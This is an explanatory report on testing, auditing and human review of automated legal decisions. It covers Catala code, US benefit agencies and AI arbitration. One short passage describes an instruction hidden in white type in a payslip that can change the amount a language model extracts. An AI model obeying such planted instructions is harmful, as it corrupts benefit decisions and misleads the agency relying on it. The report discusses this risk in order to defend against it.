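The heating program reports its conflict only when it meets a low-income household that shares a home. An agency would rather find that household before the program goes into use. Goutagny and colleagues built CUTECat to search for such cases in Catala code. It runs the program on one example and records which conditions the example met. It then reverses one condition and uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, to construct a new example. For the heating allowance, the search could go like this:

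1. It starts with an income of €0 and no sharing, and the result is €150.
2. It reverses the condition on sharing, and the program reports a conflict.
3. It reverses the condition on income, giving €1,000 and no sharing, and the result is €100.
4. It reverses the condition on sharing again, and the result is €60.

These four runs cover every path through the rules, whereas a random sample of households could easily miss a rare combination.

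The largest trial used a Catala version of the French rules on housing benefits for tenants. CUTECat generated 186,390 test cases in 6 hours and 37 minutes on a desktop computer. In a separate trial on a narrower version of the rules, the researchers planted 20 faults, for example by deleting or duplicating an exception. CUTECat found all of them, in an average of about half a second each. All 20 faults could make the program stop. CUTECat would not detect a fault that only produced a wrong amount, because the program would finish normally.

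The analysis found one real conflict in the housing rules. The law has one rule for people who share a flat and another for people who rent a single bedroom, but it does not specify which applies to someone who shares a bedroom with flatmates. Merigoux had already found this by hand and asked the relevant administrations about it. They thought the case was unlikely to arise and offered no interpretation, so the conflict remained, because resolving it requires someone with legal authority.

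CUTECat only partly handles dates and lists, so it can miss faults that depend on them. It also generates some households that cannot exist, such as one that is both in an overseas territory and in a housing zone that excludes those territories. Lawyers can rule these out by telling the programmers which combinations are possible.

### Testing without a correct answer

Finding a wrong amount requires knowing the right one. CUTECat uses round sums of money where possible so that lawyers can check its cases by hand, but at five minutes each, checking 186,390 cases would take one lawyer nearly nine years.

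Metamorphic testing avoids this work by comparing cases with one another. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, 2022) applied it to an open-source American tax program. No complete specification of correct tax software exists, and correct answers are hard to obtain. But American law follows precedent, so software should treat similar taxpayers consistently. With help from legal and tax experts, the paper derived relations between similar taxpayers from official tax publications, then generated random cases to check whether the software obeyed them.

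For example, if the law gives blind taxpayers a larger deduction, testers can run the same return twice and mark the taxpayer as blind only the second time. If the tax goes up, the software is wrong in at least one of the two cases, even though nobody has worked out the correct tax for either. Once a lawyer had approved the relation, an agency could make such pairs from CUTECat's test cases and check them all without further legal review.

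This method finds inconsistencies, so it can miss an error that is applied consistently. If the software overcharges everyone by 10%, the blind taxpayer still pays no more than the other one. Testers also need to understand the law to choose the right relation. Testers of Australia's Robodebt scheme could have compared two people with the same yearly earnings who had worked in different months, and seen that the software treated them alike. They would have recognised this as an error only if they knew that the timing of earnings mattered.

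### Language models as translators of statutes

Translating statutes by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to give the work to language models. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger showed GPT-4.1 a few examples and had it translate French tax law into Catala. The resulting code had valid syntax 88.8% of the time. A program that pays €15 instead of €150 can also have valid syntax, so this figure is at best an upper limit on the share of translations that were legally correct. Newer models may produce fewer syntax errors, but a lawyer would still have to check that the code matches the law.

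*Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) uses language models to turn legal provisions into Python code that records their structure, such as conditions and definitions. One researcher translated 332 paragraphs by hand in two weeks, spending about five minutes on each. Of these, 182 paragraphs from six laws were set aside for testing. For each new paragraph, the model receives the three most similar paragraphs from the remaining 150, along with their translations. The researcher ran every hand-written translation to check that its syntax was valid. But the translations used to score the model still depend on one person's reading of the law, so a model could score well by repeating that person's mistakes.

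*Closing the Loop* proposes a more ambitious system, in which language models would translate statutes, regulations and precedents into an extended version of Catala that can also express obligations, permissions and time. A small trusted program, separate from the models, would check legal reasoning against the translated law, and developers would use its verdicts to train better legal models. If the translation were wrong, even a flawless checking program could do harm, because training would reward the legal models for applying the wrong rule.

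A safer use would be to have two people or models independently translate the same article into code, then use a solver to find a household for which the results differ. A lawyer could then answer a specific question about that household instead of certifying pages of code, though mistakes common to both translations would stay hidden.

### Vague words, disputed facts and false information

Many legal rules depend on words such as "reasonable". If a claimant may refuse a job on reasonable grounds, the code can include a yes-or-no entry for this, but someone still has to decide what to enter. A programmer could instead define reasonable grounds as a commute of more than 90 minutes. The code would then be precise, but a parent with a 60-minute commute and no childcare could no longer make an argument that the statute allows.

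Code cannot settle a dispute about facts either. If an official believes that two flatmates are a couple and they deny it, the program can calculate the benefit both ways. The official can drop the question if the amounts are the same, but otherwise a person has to weigh the evidence.

A program proved correct for every input can still calculate a benefit from a forged payslip, because the proof does not establish that the input is true. Catala has one security advantage over a language model. It works with amounts, dates and other fixed kinds of entry, so an instruction hidden in a document in white type cannot change its rules. But if the agency uses a language model to read the payslip and enter the amount, a hidden instruction can change that amount before the Catala program starts.

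Published code also helps fraudsters, who could use a tool like CUTECat to work out which false statement pays the most. Secrecy would make this harder, but it would also prevent the outside scrutiny that found the missing overseas exception. The statute is public anyway, so an agency would do better to publish the code and focus on verifying what claimants report.

A misreading of the law is harder to catch from the code alone. Catala's layout might have helped reviewers catch the error in Robodebt, because the averaging rule would have appeared beneath a provision about fortnightly income. But a reviewer who shared the programmer's misreading would see nothing wrong, so the agency would still need to audit finished decisions.

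## Audit and human review in US benefit agencies

An audit of finished decisions usually starts with a random sample, because an agency can rarely decide every case twice. The Social Security Administration, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and Colorado's unemployment office have all used software to help decide cases, and all three have tried to measure the quality of their decisions.

### What a clean sample proves

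If a fraction p of decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n decisions contains no errors is (1 − p)^n. With 300 decisions and an error rate of 1%, that is about 5%, so an auditor who finds no errors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A simple approximation gives the limit for other sample sizes:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% requires reviewing about 3,000 decisions. At half an hour each, that takes 1,500 hours. In an agency that decides 100,000 cases a year, an error rate just under 0.1% could still mean almost 100 wrong decisions a year.

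Those errors may all fall on the same kind of claimant. Suppose software decides 100,000 claims and gets 200 wrong because it misreads one type of pension document that they all include. A random sample of 300 claims has a 55% chance of containing none of the 200. If the sample contains one, the auditor may take it for an isolated error.

In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the cases into groups and draws a set number from each. If every decision in the pension group were wrong, a draw of 30 from that group would reveal 30 errors. The auditor has to guess which groups matter. Good candidates include people affected by a recent change in the law and claims with unusual documents. Auditors also need adversarial tests for deliberate attacks, like those Brazil's National Council of Justice recommends.

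Results from a stratified sample need to be weighted by each group's share of all cases. If a tenth of all cases have a 20% error rate and the rest have a 2% rate, 100 decisions from each group will contain about 22 errors, or 11% of the sample. The rate for the whole agency is 3.8%, because the high-error group is small.

### Errors that the VA's own audits missed

In December 2021 the VA began a pilot for veterans seeking a higher disability rating for high blood pressure. Software collected blood-pressure readings and prescriptions from VA medical records on a summary sheet, and a staff member decided the claim. The sheet carried a warning that the software did not search every source, so staff still had to read the rest of the file.

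The VA Office of Inspector General reviewed 60 of the 183 claims that the pilot completed by September 2022 and found that 16 of the 60 decisions (27%) were wrong (*Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project*, 2023). The VA's routine audit had checked three of the 183 and found no errors. At a 27% error rate, three randomly chosen decisions will all be correct about 39% of the time, so finding no errors was very weak evidence that the pilot's decisions were accurate. The VA's head of quality sampling explained that the audit was unlikely to include claims from such a small project and was not designed to measure quality for a single disability.

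A larger sample would not have been enough, because reviewers missed errors in the sheets they checked. A separate internal review covered 167 of the 183 claims and reported that the summary sheets were 100% accurate, including sheets in which the inspector general found missing or incorrect information. A contractor later found deficiencies in every sheet it examined. One manager acknowledged that the internal reviewers may have been the wrong people for the task, since their expertise was not in automation. An error rate estimated from a sample is reliable only if auditors recognise the errors in it. If they notice only one in ten, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the true rate is below about 10%.

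The wrong decisions came mainly from the project's guidance to staff, not from the summary sheets. The guidance differed from the VA's manual on how to identify a veteran's predominant blood pressure and when the evidence was sufficient without a new medical examination. Although a person decided every claim, staff made the same errors because they had the same instructions.

### Benefits granted without a person

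The VA has gone further with payments to the survivors of veterans who died from a service-related condition. Since May 2020 it has used software that reads the death certificate and the application, applies fixed rules and, if the claim meets them all, grants the benefit and writes the letter. The software cannot refuse a claim and sends any it cannot grant to staff, so its mistakes are less likely to leave someone without money than Michigan's false fraud findings were.

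The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a stratified sample of 160 grants from an estimated 8,100 made in the year to August 2024. Half the sample involved high blood pressure, because early tests had suggested a greater risk of error in those claims. The evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 190 of the 8,100, or about 2%, contained errors that affected payment and led to at least $2.7 million in improper payments.

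The payments were mostly right, but nearly all the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect. Some defects were trivial, such as information listed in the wrong order on internal code sheets. More serious defects left survivors without the explanation that the law required. Most decisions named only the death certificate as evidence, and at least 7,000 notices omitted the "favorable findings", the facts that the VA had decided in the survivor's favour. These findings generally bind later decision-makers, so a survivor may need a record of them if the VA questions the benefit years later.

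An analyst reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, before the system was in use, and the VA closed the report that month without changing anything. Later audits could easily miss the problem because the checklist for automated decisions focused on whether the software extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right outcome. The checklist for staff decisions also covered the evidence summary and other legal requirements. In July 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation to revise the automated checklist.

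The software also did not produce the long written explanation that the VA's manual required for each decision. The VA resolved this in March 2025, after hearing the inspector general's findings, by dropping the requirement for all survivor claims. Short explanations may be adequate in many cases, as the inspector general accepted, but the software cannot identify the cases that need a longer one.

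The PACT Act of 2022, which expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances, also required the VA to give Congress a modernisation plan that addressed several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The plan did not disclose that software was granting some survivor claims with no human involvement.

### How staff compare

VA staff make many errors without automation. The VA Office of Inspector General's *The PACT Act Has Complicated Determining When Veterans’ Benefits Payments Should Take Effect* (2025) examined 100 claims from the law's first year. It estimated that staff had set the wrong start date for benefits in 31,400 of 131,000 claims, or 24%. If the 100 claims were equivalent to a simple random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 33%. The VA's written procedure only linked to the relevant regulation, and early training lacked examples.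 Staff had two software tools for working out dates, but one was outdated and the other could not account for the new law.

The VA Office of Inspector General (2026) found errors in about 34% of 27,100 cases in which staff proposed or made cuts to disability compensation. Some veterans had not received sufficient notice before the VA acted, so this problem also occurs when people, not just software, handle cases.

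About 20% of the PACT Act claims had date errors that led to improper payments, compared with at least 2% of the automated survivor grants. These rates are not a fair comparison of staff and software, because the software decides only the claims that fit its rules and leaves the rest to staff. The automated errors were also more expensive, which an audit that only counted errors would miss. Dividing the inspector general's minimum totals by the number of errors gives roughly $14,000 for each automated error and $260 for each date error. This is probably because a benefit granted by mistake can continue every month, while a wrong start date often affects only the first payments.

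### Social Security: learning from reversals

When Social Security denies a disability claim, the claimant can ask for reconsideration, then for a hearing before one of about 1,500 judges. The Appeals Council, the agency's last level of appeal, can review the judge's decision, and after that the claimant can go to federal court. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 before receiving a final decision. A quality programme that slowed the process further could do serious harm.

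The Appeals Council's analysts used to write free-form notes about each case. In the mid-2000s the agency began replacing these with an electronic form that led staff through the legal questions in order, based on a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision. The form also recorded why the council or a federal court had sent a case back. Staff used this information to map which errors were common in which hearing offices, and then studied individual judges' work in "focused reviews".

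They found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges had adopted shortcuts that usually, but not always, led to acceptable decisions. The agency responded with training and hundreds of changes to its procedural guidance. In Australia, by contrast, tribunal members repeatedly rejected Robodebt's income averaging, but the department continued to use it.

Recording the reason for each reversal makes a fault that affects many decisions much easier to see. Suppose an appeal body reverses 500 decisions a year for 20 different reasons, with about 25 reversals for each. A new fault then adds 50 reversals for one of those reasons. The total rises by only 10%, which managers might attribute to a busy year, but the count for that reason triples.

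Reversals are an incomplete measure of errors. People rarely appeal when they are wrongly granted benefits, and many who are wrongly refused never appeal. Glaze and colleagues point out that reviewers differ from one another, so a change in the reversal rate may reflect a change in who reviews the cases.

### Software that checks the draft

Social Security also has a program called Insight, which checks decisions for about 30 possible quality problems. Insight extracts the findings and reasoning from the text, retrieves the claimant's data from agency records, and looks for inconsistencies. For example, it can compare an age-related rule cited in a draft with the claimant's date of birth. Hearing staff use it before issuing a decision, and appeals staff use it on decisions under review.

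The agency's own studies found that using Insight was associated with better correction of drafts, better detection of problems on appeal and faster work. In an early voluntary release, it did not slow staff down, and a large majority of those surveyed found its feedback accurate and easy to interpret. These results are encouraging, but staff who choose to use a tool may differ from those who do not. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and on the rate of returned cases have been limited.

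Insight's checks also depend on what the draft contains. If a judge overlooks a medical report and writes a consistent decision without it, the program may have nothing to flag. It is most useful for catching errors that make the draft contradict the records.

The agency built another model to predict which claimants were likely to win, and used the predictions to move their cases forward in the queue. It did not show the predictions to adjudicators, to avoid prejudicing their decisions. The model classed about 10% of cases as likely wins, although the usual rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5% to 3%. Because the agency used the predictions only for scheduling, a wrong one affected how long a claimant waited but did not directly influence the decision.

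### Colorado's trial of a language-model assistant

An unemployment adjudicator often has to ask the worker and the employer further questions before deciding a claim. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that the researchers developed for this task with the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department. One language model suggests topics, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift, and a second drafts questions about the topics the adjudicator chooses. Both models were small enough to run inside the agency's secure system, and the researchers trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples based on experienced adjudicators' questions.

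They tested the assistant on 200 past claims from people who had left their jobs voluntarily:

1. Eight adjudicators worked on about ten claims a week. The researchers randomly assigned each adjudicator to start with or without the assistant, and then switched the condition every week.
2. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the assistant and two without, and this produced 788 drafts.
3. Six people from the agency's quality team and senior management compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

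The assistant saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. It sped up some simple cases, but on complex ones the adjudicators spent the saved time editing. They asked an average of 4.3 questions with it and 3.8 without it, and the reviewers found no overall improvement in quality. All eight adjudicators still called it useful, so an agency that relied on a satisfaction survey would probably have bought it.

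A comparison with old files would also have been misleading. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to the agency's original ones in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the originals in 31%. Magesh and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement, but there were only 90 comparisons and the difference does not meet the usual standard for statistical significance. More importantly, reviewers also preferred the questions written during the trial by adjudicators without the assistant to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, or may have worked more carefully because they had no backlog and knew that researchers were studying them.

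The assistant may help some people more than others. Two adjudicators whose unaided drafts had been worse than their colleagues' said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Such a tool might therefore reduce differences between adjudicators, but two people are too few to establish this.

The trial measured the quality of the questions and the time taken to write them. It did not test whether better questions led to more accurate decisions, which would have required following new claims to the end.

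### People who see a machine's recommendation

Human reviewers can fail by accepting a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias, or by ignoring its good advice. Magesh and colleagues found little sign of either in Colorado. Adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged in only 22% of cases and discarded it almost entirely in 1%. Reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones, so the adjudicators' edits improved the model's work.

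American judges also seem fairly resistant to automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of a pretrial risk score, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their rate of mistaken predictions was not significantly different from that of judges who did not see it. A study of sentencing in Virginia found that the influence of the recommendations declined over time, whereas it would have grown if judges had come to rely on them more.

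Human reviewers can overturn correct decisions as well as wrong ones, and whether an override helps depends on who makes it. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, some made better decisions than the algorithm by using information it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although having one did little to predict misconduct. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

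Magesh and colleagues cite a trial in which software engineers with an AI assistant wrote code with more security weaknesses than those without one, and were more confident that their code was secure. An official who approves a fluent machine-written draft, or an arbitrator who signs one, could be overconfident in the same way. The studies of judges offer little guidance here, because those judges were given a risk score to weigh, not a draft with the reasons already written.

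Seeing the decision they are checking can bias auditors. An agency can avoid this by having a reviewer decide the case again from the original file, without seeing the first decision. A third person then needs to settle any disagreements. Suppose software wrongly decides 1% of yes-or-no cases and reviewers wrongly decide 5%, independently. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 59 times, and the reviewer will be wrong in about 50 of those. Treating every disagreement as a software error would make the software's error rate look almost six times as high as it is.

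### When checking time is short

The adjudicators in Colorado had no backlog, unlike most people who review machine output in benefits offices. Benjamin Krause, a lawyer for veterans quoted in Law Week Colorado's *AI at the VA*, says VA staff have heavy caseloads and performance quotas and cannot read a file of 10,000 pages. Reading one at two seconds a page would take more than five and a half hours. Krause says staff often "look at what the system says and hit go".

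This account comes from one lawyer, who does not say how often it happens. The article cites an inspector general's review of PACT Act claims as support, but if this is the 2025 review of start dates, the inspector general blamed poor guidance, tools and training. Good experiments on the effect of quotas would vary how much time reviewers have and plant known errors in the drafts they review.

An examiner with little time may catch more errors by closely reading the drafts most likely to be wrong than by checking every draft quickly. Suppose an examiner receives 40 drafts in an eight-hour day, two of them wrong. Spending 12 minutes on each might catch 20% of the errors, or 0.4 a day. Spending an hour on each of eight drafts might catch 90% of their errors. If the eight are chosen at random, the examiner would catch about 0.36 errors a day, nearly the same number. If a screening tool selects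 drafts that are three times as likely to be wrong, the examiner would catch about 1.1 a day. The other 32 drafts would go out unread, so the examiner should still choose a few of the eight at random to find errors that the tool misses.

*When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) analyses a related arrangement mathematically. One AI system produces drafts, a language model screens them, and people give final approval. Screening helps when human reviewers are the bottleneck, because they see fewer bad drafts. But every good draft that the screener rejects goes back for unnecessary rework, so more screening reduces total output when the drafting system is already overloaded. Lin and Zhang measure success by the number of drafts that pass human review, which does not show whether a hurried reviewer was right to approve them.

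### Matching safeguards to risk

Ho, who worked on both the Social Security and Colorado studies, also argued for graded safeguards with Martin and other colleagues. They criticised March 2024 federal guidance for sorting AI systems into those that affect people's rights and those that do not, and for applying one set of minimum procedures to the first group. They argued that two tools in the same benefits office can differ more in risk than tools in different fields. For example, public consultation makes sense before software starts deciding claims, but not before staff get a better way to search for documents.

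Extra rights can also disadvantage other claimants. If people could opt out of software that only checks forms for blank answers, the agency would have to maintain a second, manual process, and everyone might wait longer. The random checks that Martin and colleagues prefer can reveal when accuracy declines because conditions have changed, and they keep staff in practice at doing the work themselves.

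The main objection is that small uses of AI can together amount to making the decision. An agency might use one tool to read documents, another to select relevant passages, a third to summarise them, a fourth to flag problems and a fifth to draft the reasons. If each independently changes the outcome in 1% of cases, together they affect about 4.9%, or 4,900 cases in 100,000. The examiner who signs the decision may never have opened the original documents. Labels can also hide the tools' combined influence. Krause says the VA calls many of its AI tools "automation" or "bots", and that these unclear terms have led to uneven safeguards.

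Graded safeguards can meet this objection if the agency assesses the whole chain of tools. It could give a random sample of original files to examiners who see none of the software's output, and compare their decisions with those the agency issued. If the decisions differ clearly more often than those of two examiners working alone, the tools together are influencing outcomes and need stronger safeguards, even if each one looks clerical on its own.

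## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Unlike a veteran claiming benefits, two companies in a dispute can choose who decides it. In arbitration, they agree to accept a private person's ruling, called an award, instead of going to court. The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body founded in 1926, supplies arbitrators and rules for such cases. Since November 2025 it has also offered an "AI Arbitrator", which drafts the award for a human arbitrator to revise and sign. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first award-generating tool from a major arbitral institution.

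### From submission to award

The tool handles construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process:

1. Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
2. The AI writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties comment on it.
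3. A human arbitrator reviews this material and edits the AI's summary of the issues.
4. The AI analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
5. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises, signs and issues.

The parties never see the analyses or the draft award. The association says only the human decides the case. But according to WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026), the association's rules have the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". The arbitrator therefore starts from the AI's decision, whereas judges in Shenzhen reach their own decision before the model writes anything.

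### Training, savings and cases so far

The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) reports that the association trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards and further examples labelled by experts. The association built the tool with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey. Two construction lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) say the training set had about 1,400 cases.

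All the published savings figures come from the association itself. It claims the tool cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25%. It also told Bloomberg Government that a case could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40% to 50% (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026). The association published its percentages in 2025, but the tool had not produced an award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The percentages must therefore have come from tests or projections, and they don't show what happens in a contested case.

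Quinn Emanuel attributes the lack of awards partly to the rule that both parties must agree to use the tool. More parties may want to use it than can get the other side to agree. The association's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, said the association had been flooded with requests, as quoted in *SB 574* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill.

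The association had promised to add industries, dispute types and larger claims in 2026. In March it still offered the tool only for construction disputes and expected to expand later in the year. It eventually wants to cover consumer and employment cases, where one party usually writes the contract and the other has little choice about signing it.

### Arbitration without a human

The American company Fortuna Arbitration wants to remove the human arbitrator. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) describes its system, Arbitrus.ai, which handles a dispute from filing to award. Gandall is the company's chief executive and McLaren its chief technology officer. They offer a flat price of $10,000 for disputes that they say now cost $100,000.

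The testers ran Arbitrus.ai on 100 hypothetical disputes and graded the results themselves. They report no hallucinations (invented material), no incomplete answers, and two sources that did not support the text. Even if the grading was correct, finding no errors of a given type in 100 disputes is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

Their legal argument rests on the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925:

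1. Section 2 makes a written agreement to arbitrate enforceable, unless ordinary contract law provides a reason to cancel it.
2. Section 5 says that if the agreement sets out a method for appointing the arbitrator, that method must be followed.
3. The parties can therefore name a machine, and a court should enforce that choice like any other term of the contract.

Gandall and colleagues compare a contract to a constitution under which the two parties may choose their own judge. The argument is strongest when two companies negotiated the clause and weaker when a customer clicked "accept", because the exception in Section 2 lets courts refuse to enforce terms that are grossly unfair under ordinary contract law.

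The Act also never defines an arbitrator. Amy Schmitz, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, agrees that the Act tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, but she thinks an award that no human has approved might not be enforceable. A court could decide that a machine's ruling isn't arbitration. The contract might still bind the parties to the ruling, just as two people can agree to accept a surveyor's valuation, but the winner would lose the Act's quick procedure for turning an award into a court judgment.

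### Consent and its consequences

Robodebt was unlawful because the government had no statutory basis for the debts it claimed. An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' consent, and the law assumes that people who chose their decision-maker also accepted the risk of a mistake. Under Section 10 of the Act, a court can set an award aside on only four grounds:

- someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means;
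- an arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial;
- an arbitrator committed misconduct, such as refusing to hear important evidence, that harmed a party's rights;
- the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they made no final and definite award.

An ordinary error of law or fact is not among the Act's grounds. The parties cannot add it by contract, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that those grounds are exclusive.

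In most countries, the New York Convention of 1958 governs the enforcement of foreign awards. It lets a court refuse enforcement on similarly narrow grounds, including that a party could not present its case, that the tribunal or procedure was not what the parties had agreed, or that enforcement would violate the country's public policy.

A party who agreed to the AI Arbitrator would struggle to argue that the human arbitrator exceeded their powers by using it. A better argument would be that the arbitrator signed the AI's draft without exercising the independent judgment the parties agreed to. Misconduct might apply if the draft ignored a decisive document that the arbitrator never opened. Either claim would be hard to prove, because a party who has not seen the draft can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

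Public policy is more of a threat to Arbitrus.ai than to the association's AI arbitrator. According to contributors to *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025), France and the United Arab Emirates require a human arbitrator. The human signature on the association's awards reduces this risk, though a court could still ask whether the person who signed actually decided the case.

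### Two awards that parties challenged

In both of the main cases so far, an arbitrator allegedly used AI without the parties' agreement. In the first, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer brought a claim against the company that runs the Steam video game store. The arbitrator ruled for Valve on 7 January 2025, 15 days after the final brief. The consumer, LaPaglia, asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, arguing that the arbitrator had committed misconduct and exceeded his powers by handing his role to AI.

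The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces the arguments. LaPaglia's lawyers pointed to statements in the award that had no source in the record, including one about horror content on the gaming platform Roblox. They had also asked ChatGPT, which answered that the Roblox passage was probably machine-written. Valve replied that this was their only real evidence, and that an arbitrator in another matter had sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for submitting fake citations generated by AI.

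ChatGPT's opinion is poor evidence, since language models cannot reliably recognise machine-written text. The complaint about facts from outside the record is more serious, because LaPaglia had no chance to answer them. But a human arbitrator could also have added those facts from general knowledge or a web search.

The court dismissed the case in December 2025 without deciding any of this. The Arbitration Act does not itself give federal courts power to hear such a petition, and the amount at stake did not exceed the $75,000 required for a dispute between citizens of different states. A later Supreme Court ruling, *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties* (2026), will let some losing parties avoid this obstacle. Under that ruling, a federal court that paused a lawsuit for arbitration can also rule on the resulting award, according to the College of Commercial Arbitrators' *Feliu Case Summaries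 June 2026* (2026). Other losing parties may have to use state courts.

In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, decided on 22 April 2026, a Canadian court annulled an arbitral award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated his decision to AI. A medical clinic had claimed C$1,225,000 from a health authority, and the arbitrator had dismissed the claim because the clinic missed a 90-day deadline. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that every legal source in the award was fictitious. The court rejected the public policy argument because an error of law is not enough to annul an award on that ground.

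The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, gave a trade journal a different account. He said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, AI had less influence on his decision than it would have under the American Arbitration Association's normal process. The important differences are that the parties in Quebec had not agreed to the use of AI and that the false sources were the award's only legal support. The judge said that an award might survive if AI use was minimal or peripheral.

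An American court might have upheld the same award. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, doubts that an invented citation alone would meet the Act's test. The Quebec error was also unusually easy to find, because anyone can look up a citation and see that the case does not exist. That check would not catch a draft that misapplies real cases.

### California's ban on delegation

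In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 574, which takes effect in January 2027 and bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill. Puri, a former San Francisco judge, had predicted in April in *AI in ADR* (2026) that the bill would make the AI Arbitrator virtually unusable in the state.

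Puri was discussing an earlier version, which also told arbitrators to avoid giving AI any task that could influence a decision. The final law dropped that sentence but does not define the decision-making process. WilmerHale therefore thinks it is unclear whether careful human review is enough when a machine has already made a preliminary decision. A court may also have to decide whether the state can restrict AI at all, because the federal Act overrides state laws that interfere with the basic features of arbitration. Horton thinks a complete ban would be vulnerable on this ground.

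### An error that no court corrects

Narrow court review makes sense when each arbitrator's mistakes affect only a few cases, but it is riskier when one model drafts all the awards. Suppose the AI decides 2,000 disputes a year and wrongly rejects 100 claims because the builder reported a delay late, although the contract excuses late notice. At $30,000 a claim, builders would lose $3 million a year, and none of them could have the award set aside for that error alone. People with Robodebts could at least win their own appeals, even though the scheme continued.

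The training data may already contain errors of this kind. A model trained on court judgments can also learn from the appeals that overturned some of them, but most past arbitration awards were never reviewed for legal error. If arbitrators often misread the clause on late notice, the model could learn their misreading as the rule. Daniel Guadalupe, a lawyer who contributed to Er and colleagues' collection, raises a similar concern about home improvement cases, where past awards may have favoured owners over contractors.

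The association lists only nine human reviewers, so in this example each would see the faulty reasoning about 11 times a year and might recognise the pattern. If all nine accept the reasoning, however, the fault could continue indefinitely, especially as awards are generally confidential and outsiders cannot compare them. The association could guard against this by having other arbitrators decide a random sample of cases afresh. It could also offer a private appeal for errors of law, since the limits in Section 10 apply only to courts.

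### The party that appears a thousand times

Companies with many disputes already keep notes on how individual arbitrators rule. A model can also give one side a thousand practice rulings, which a human arbitrator would never do. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. It lets one party submit its side of a dispute and receive a non-binding decision. The law firm Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) advises parties to write submissions that AI can read easily, and notes that parties can test their submissions in the simulator first.

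Both sides can use the simulator, but a frequent user gains far more from it. Suppose a company has 1,000 disputes a year worth $20,000 each, and its lawyers could spend $20,000 of their time finding wording that raises its chance of winning each one by two percentage points. The company would gain an average of $400,000 a year. A subcontractor with one such dispute would gain only $400 from the same $20,000 of work. If the association limited access to the simulator, a large company could build its own imitation of the AI Arbitrator to test arguments, which two of Er and colleagues' contributors call a "shadow" model.

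The company can also use the simulator to decide when to opt in. It could propose the AI Arbitrator only for disputes it expects the model to decide in its favour, and insist on an ordinary arbitrator for the rest. The opponent can refuse, but may not know why the company made the offer.

Gandall and colleagues would like a machine to tell people in advance how it would rule, but their own system, Arbitrus.ai, does not do this because private advice to one party might count as partiality under the Act. The association's simulator is easier to defend because it is non-binding and open to everyone. It may also help a small builder who can't afford a lawyer's opinion on whether to bring a claim.

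### How far the safeguards go

The association's main reply to these concerns is that nobody has to use the system. That is a good answer when both sides are businesses and choose it after the dispute has begun, because they know what is at stake. It is weaker when the parties agreed in advance, in a contract that one of them drafted. If the tool expands to consumer and employment cases, requiring fresh consent after each dispute arises would keep its use voluntary.

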